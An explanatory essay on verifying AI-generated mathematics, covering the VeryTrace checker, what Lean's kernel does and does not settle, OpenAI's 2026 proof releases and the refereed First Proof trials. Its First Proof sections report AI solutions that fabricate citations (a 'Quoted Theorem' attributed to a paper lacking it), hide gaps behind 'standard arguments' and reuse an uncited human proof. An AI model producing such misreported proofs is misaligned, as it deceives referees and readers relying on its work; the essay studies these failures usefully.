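*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a chain into a small programming language instead of logical formulas. A step can compute a value, take an assumption from the problem, make a deduction or state the conclusion. Each step also lists the earlier steps it relies on, and a running record holds the current value of every variable.

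A program checks that no step relies on a later one, repeats every calculation and compares the results with the recorded ones. It also checks that the chain respects the problem's constraints, for example by checking a robot's position after every move if the robot must avoid certain cells. Where a deduction depends on the meaning of ordinary language, a language model checks that step alone. If a step fails, the model that wrote the chain receives a report, for example that step 12 gives 42 but the chain recorded 35, and repairs that part. The system then translates and checks the new version.

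Zhong and colleagues worried that a model translating a flawed chain might leave out parts of the problem that conflict with it, so they use two separate calls. The first call gets only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. The second uses that list to translate the chain.

In the garden problem, a mechanical check of the arithmetic would pass 4 × 8 = 32. But if the first call had recorded that the fence's length must be twice the sum of the sides, the program would find that 32 does not equal 24 and flag the step. The separation helps when the two calls produce different interpretations of the problem. If the same model uses the area formula in both calls, the check misses the error. When Zhong and colleagues tested the separation, it seemed to help most with long chains and mathematics.

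VeryTrace raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, robot planning, and working out family relationships from short stories, without special training or worked examples. The repair loop also gives the model more attempts, which can raise accuracy even when the feedback is poor.

### What a proof assistant settles

A proof assistant requires every step to be formal, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks them all, so hard-to-translate steps cannot be left for a model to audit. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. It comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that the kernel has already checked.

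This makes Lean good at exposing the errors that readers find hardest to see. If a model checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, it has proved only those three cases, and the claim about every n remains unproved in Lean. Lean also catches skipped steps, the most common fault in the IneqMath audit, because the proof fails without them.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Here are two statements about fractions, each with a proof that Lean accepts:

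```
example : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num
example : (36 : ℕ) / 64 = 3 / 4 := by norm_num
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. `norm_num` is a procedure that does the arithmetic and gives the kernel a proof to check. The first line is the correct result that a chain can reach by crossing out the sixes. The second looks like the false result that the same trick gives for 36/64, which equals 9/16.

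Lean's kernel correctly accepts both proofs. ℚ stands for fractions and ℕ for whole numbers, and dividing whole numbers in Lean drops the remainder. In the second theorem, 36/64 and 3/4 therefore both become 0, and 0 = 0 is true. If the second line used ℚ instead, no proof would exist. Only a reader who knows how division works in ℕ can see that the second theorem is not about fractions.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's review of an OpenAI release, describes this kind of mistake as one that gives no warning and leaves a theorem that is "true and off target". The review also looks for shortcuts in the code. The word "sorry" marks a gap that Lean provisionally accepts, and a gap in one lemma affects everything built on it. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof, or use a command that hands part of the checking to a larger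 and less trusted program.

SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) that all ten results in OpenAI's August 2026 release came with Lean proofs, none containing a "sorry". noze found no added axioms in the main files. A computer can search for such shortcuts, but a person has to read the statement. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way, with reviewers examining each new problem and a program verifying the solutions.

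The kernel itself can contain errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a proof of something false. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, regards Lean code as an important sign that a theorem is right, but recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it.

In mathematics, AI has taken over much of the work of using proof assistants, which Zhong and colleagues describe as demanding expert knowledge and extensive manual effort. In September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last entry on a well-known list of 100 challenges for proof assistants, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Buzzard had been working on a formal proof himself. Taylor offers instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model check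 their own papers in Lean.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%. OpenAI lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

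In one of the results with a Lean proof, the model showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper runs to 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for a misleading statement. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can study those nine lines and the definition, and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof instead of reading the 199 pages.

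Lean code does not always cover a paper's main result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Buzzard's finding that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise and had probably published some unfinished formalisations. If the 42% includes such cases in the same proportion, the share with a checked main result is closer to 36%.

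Even when the code states a main theorem, someone still has to compare that statement with the original conjecture. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the two matched for the release. A month later, Buzzard noted that for many of the results, nobody had systematically run the tests he recommends.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. That is only weak evidence that Lean code protects against errors, because one mistake caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the papers had no Lean code. A better reason to expect protection is that a sign error in an argument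 stops a Lean proof from going through, although a sign error in the statement being proved may not.

Another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes a warning in the project's own notes that some results without formal proofs "could have issues".

Errors can also spread between papers that depend on one another, as they do between the steps of a chain. The release contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and a fault in either could undermine it. A complete Lean proof has to include such results or state them as assumptions.

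A formally checked theorem can be much narrower than the claims in the papers around it. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers arguing that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report records that Lean accepted a proof for one such space. The papers also argue that infinitely many exist, which a Lean proof of a single counterexample does not establish.

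### Where formal checking does not reach

Formal checking can't establish facts about the world. VeriCoT takes Charlie's birth year from the question, and if that year is wrong, every later step will follow from a false premise. In a biomedical chain, the premises come from research abstracts. A solver can show that a conclusion follows from an abstract, but it can't show whether the study behind the abstract was well designed.

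Other steps depend on judgement. The formula for Charlie treats "lives with" as a yes or no. If he spends the school year in a dormitory and the summer with Bob, a lawyer would argue about whether he lives with his parent, but the translator has to decide before the solver can start. If the translator decides that he does, the solver will confirm that he qualifies, even if a court would have said no.

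Even in mathematics, a question may have no agreed formal statement. The homotopy hypothesis identifies certain kinds of geometric space with algebraic objects called infinity-groupoids, which mathematicians have defined in several ways. The hypothesis is nearly immediate under some definitions and hard to prove under others. theHigherGeometer believes that the Lean code for OpenAI's paper on the hypothesis leaves out the main theorem. Anyone completing the code would first have to choose a definition, and mathematicians could accept every line of the proof and still disagree about whether it answers the original question.

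## Research proofs refereed by mathematicians

Proof assistants can check only formal proofs, and most research mathematics is still written in ordinary language, so mathematicians usually judge a new proof by reading it. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tested AI systems this way three times in 2026. The contributors took the problems from their own research and had not published their solutions, so a model could not look up the proof, and the referees had to judge the whole argument.

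### From an open trial to blind refereeing

The first round, in February, was informal. The organisers published ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week, and released their own solutions without grading the submissions. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check.

People had also helped the models to varying degrees. Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, as judged by people. Results like these cannot show how often a model gets a proof right by itself.

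For the second round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every test themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They chose ten problems that had human proofs of at most eight pages and that several leading models had failed in earlier trials. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One entry was a single query to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had not been part of the earlier trials. The other three were harnesses, meaning code that calls one or more models repeatedly, for example to draft, criticise and revise a proof.

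About 30 mathematicians refereed the solutions, which were labeled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. Two or three experts read each solution. They called for minor revisions if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix any error without further review, and for major revisions or rejection if an error needed more work. A correct solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however badly written. The first two ratings in the table count as passes.

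| System | Base model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Single query | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because errors in OpenAI's service kept it from answering Problem 6. Timeouts also corrupted part of Momus's run, so its score may understate its ability. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the single query and passed the same five problems.

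Not every pass reflects a new argument. Problem 2 is a variant of a theorem that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, published in 2025, and all three successful solutions adapted his proof. Two of them did not cite it, although one followed it line by line in places and kept its labels.

The referees did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June solutions into a test for proof checkers. It left out one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept only the 16 of about 30 solutions on which the referees agreed. Some disagreements were small. On ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1, for instance, one referee asked for minor revisions and the other found it essentially flawless.

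### Detail in the easy parts, a gap at the hardest step

The referees repeatedly complained that the AI solutions worked through routine parts in meticulous detail but skipped over the hardest step. A solution to Problem 9, for example, explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. For the hardest step, some solutions asserted that it followed from "standard arguments", while others cited papers that did not contain the result. The single query's solution to Problem 8 covered easy material at length but gave only a vague paragraph for the crucial step.

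Readers tend to miss omissions more than other errors, and a false citation makes an omission even harder to notice. The reader sees a claim and a reference in place of an argument, and has to know the literature or open the cited paper to discover that the claim is unsupported.

Problem 4 produced the most extreme example. The problem concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes that never enlarge the area of any surface, and asks for a proof of limits on the size of the target box. The single query stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem, and credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. That paper contains no such statement. The query then deduced the required result trivially from the theorem.

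All three referees caught the false quotation, but a checker that tested only whether each step followed from the earlier ones would accept everything after it. No system solved this problem. ProofCouncil made some real progress, and its output stated clearly that it had not proved the result.

The error in the single query's solution to Problem 5 was subtler. The problem asks whether an equation with random noise can have more than one equilibrium distribution. The solution needed a certain property to hold for every starting state, a requirement labelled the "key point" in its text, but the result it cited gives the property only for almost every state, meaning all states outside a set of probability zero. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem took a different route from the human proof, and all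 three referees rated it essentially flawless.

### The same false step from two systems

Problem 3 concerns coins that each show 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The coins have weights that add up to 1, so their weighted total is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

Some values are easy to rule out. With three equal weights and p between 1/3 and 1/2, the total reaches p only if at least two coins show 1. That has probability 3p² − 2p³, which is less than p throughout the range (0.352 at p = 0.4). With two equal weights and p between 1/2 and 1, both coins must show 1, which has probability only p².

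The hard part is proving the inequality for smaller p. The contributors proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the problem to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. They suspect that proving it for all p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the conjecture.

The single query and the UCLA harness both tried to cover the whole range up to 1/3. Each relied on two lemmas, or intermediate results, the first comparing arbitrary weights with equal ones and the second dealing with the equal case. Both systems cited papers for their lemmas, but the referees could not find the lemmas in those papers. The referees constructed a counterexample to the harness's first lemma. They also noted that even a slightly weaker form of the single query's first lemma would settle a version of another open conjecture.

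The harness cost $637 to run on this problem, and the single query cost $16. Both used GPT-5.5 Pro, and they made much the same mistake despite the harness's extra work. This looks like a correlated error, although one problem is weak evidence.

ProofCouncil used the same base model but claimed a narrower result. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive integer k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appeared to be new, and the solution passed with minor revisions.

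### How ProofCouncil drafts and checks a proof

Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe the version they entered in June. It works in rounds:

1. An author model writes the proof, a file of research notes and a bibliography. It can run code and search the web.
2. A critic reads the proof paragraph by paragraph, looks up the cited results and reports any gaps or errors. It is the same model as the author, GPT-5.5 Pro, but works in a separate conversation.
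3. The author revises the proof. It can put a question to a council of three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which answer without seeing one another's replies. It can also send a calculation or a literature search to another agent that has specialised algebra software.
4. The critic remembers its earlier reviews, but the system replaces it with a new one every three rounds.
5. If the critic accepts the proof, a fresh critic reads it without the earlier reviews. The system treats the problem as solved only if the fresh critic also accepts the proof and the author has declared it ready.

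The loop otherwise ends when it reaches its limit on rounds, money or time. A critic checks a whole draft at a time, so the author may build many pages on a wrong step before a critic sees the mistake.

On Problem 10, the critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted seven different drafts, and fresh critics rejected every one. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. Both kinds of critic used the same model, so the difference probably came from the conversation history. A critic whose history includes the author's answers to each of its objections may accept a proof that it would reject on a first reading.

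Google DeepMind's Aletheia (2026) also separates generating, checking and revising. Its developers found that a model checking its solution in a separate step can recognise flaws it overlooked while writing. They suggest that the long chain of thought behind a wrong solution can make it seem better supported than it is, and that a checker avoids this problem if it sees only the finished text. ProofCouncil partly applies this idea, since its final critic sees the research notes but not the author's comments on the draft.

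### Errors that a fresh critic shares

A model keeps its weaknesses in a fresh conversation. On Problem 8, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a supposedly known fact about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. Of the two papers cited for this fact, one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

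Schmitt and colleagues then tested how much help GPT-5.5 Pro needed to judge this proof correctly. When given only the submission, it partly identified the weak point but underestimated how much was missing and recommended minor revisions. When also given the human solution, it recommended major revisions. It did not fully conclude that the central claim was unproved until it was given the referees' reports. A user with a new problem has no human solution to give the model.

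The critic also rejected every draft of the solution to Problem 3, although the referees passed the solution. Schmitt and colleagues count this as a failure, but the critic was instructed to accept only a complete solution, and the draft left many values of p unsettled. The referees knew that the contributors had not settled them all either.

A misreading of the problem that the critic shares is even harder to catch, because the critic is unlikely to object to it. Before the June test, Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from mathematicians and received feedback on 21 of its outputs. The mathematicians judged 5 to be complete solutions and 2 promising, found useful partial progress in 8, and saw no errors but little progress in 4. The other 2 reflected such a misreading and were correct solutions to easier versions of the problems.

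These examples are also relevant to results that only a model has graded. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer UCLA harness called Ansatz on the June problems. Its own model checker accepted complete solutions to nine of the ten, including Problem 4, which every system had failed in June. The researchers counted a partial answer to Problem 3 as a tenth pass. They caution that these verdicts differ from expert validation. ProofCouncil's critic had also accepted a proof of Problem 8.

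### One query and a harness in October

The third round, in October, used ten new problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions of five systems, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that a single query to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems correctly for a total of $36, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. These counts disregard flaws in citations and writing.

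The newer base model accounts for much of the progress since June. One query to GPT-6 Astra solved at least as many problems as the June version of ProofCouncil, at about 1% of the cost, although it solved different ones. ProofCouncil still solved two more problems than a single query, the same lead as in June, when it passed six of the nine problems that both had attempted and GPT-5.5 Pro passed four. First Proof describes ProofCouncil's nine solved problems as two more than in June, although the official June report recorded six passes. The comparison may count Problem 6 as solved in June, because the organisers thought ProofCouncil would probably have solved it without the technical fault.

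The other entrants show that a harness does not guarantee a better result. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Siege used Claude Opus 5.5 and that MerLean, from an academic team, used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five systems passed nine, seven, four, three and zero problems. MerLean therefore passed at most four, fewer than one of its own base models passed with a single query.

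Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, was the only system with no passes. All its submissions contained major errors. The total cost was about $2,000. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

ProofCouncil also improved the citations, which the referees judged adequate in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four of GPT-6 Astra's ten. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions still received a negative average score for exposition. Poor exposition makes errors more likely to go unnoticed, because a referee has to reconstruct the argument before judging it.

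### What the two extra solutions cannot show

ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much as the single query, or about $930 for each additional problem solved. The two entries differed in several ways besides the critic, so the critic may not be the reason ProofCouncil solved more problems.

The harness made many more attempts. If GPT-6 Astra solved a certain problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one correct proof in 52 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵², or 99.6%. More attempts could produce the missing proofs without any critic, but something would still have to pick out the correct one. In a harness that revises its drafts, the critic guides new attempts and decides when to stop, so its contribution is hard to separate from the effect of trying again.

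ProofCouncil also used stronger or different models. Its October version called GPT-6 Astra Pro as well as GPT-6 Astra, two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June, the council's members contributed ideas to several proofs, and the agent with the algebra software found counterexamples to some of the author's claims. Any of these could have supplied the step that a single query missed.

To isolate the critic's effect, the organisers would have to run the same author with the same models, tools and budget, but replace the critic's reports with a plain request to try again. They would also need a fixed rule for choosing the final draft. Ten problems would be too few for a precise answer. If each system solved one problem that the other did not, the cause could be chance or skill, and even a lead of two could be luck. The similar lead in June makes luck a less likely explanation for the whole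 gap.

### When a wrong answer costs more than none

In June, a wrong proof scored no lower than a blank answer. In October, the referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so that a system could lose points for a wrong answer. A blank or openly partial answer scored 0, and a pass required 0.5.

In the simplest case, a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If a system's proof is right with probability p, its expected score is

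p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The system should therefore submit the proof only if p is above 1/2. If a typical wrong proof scores −0.5 instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. Either way, the system has to estimate its own reliability, which is difficult if it tends to accept gaps in its own proofs.

Siege submitted nothing for Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, as Jiang and colleagues note in their paper on Ansatz. It passed three or four of the five problems it answered, or 60% or 80%. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and passed seven, or 70%. Siege's answers were therefore not clearly more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, even though Siege answered only half the problems. If a pass earned 1 point, a failure −1 and no submission 0, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 4 and Siege 1 or 3.

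Siege had not taken part in June, so nobody can tell how many of these problems it would have attempted without the penalty. Each of the ten problems, including the five Siege withheld, was solved by at least one AI system.
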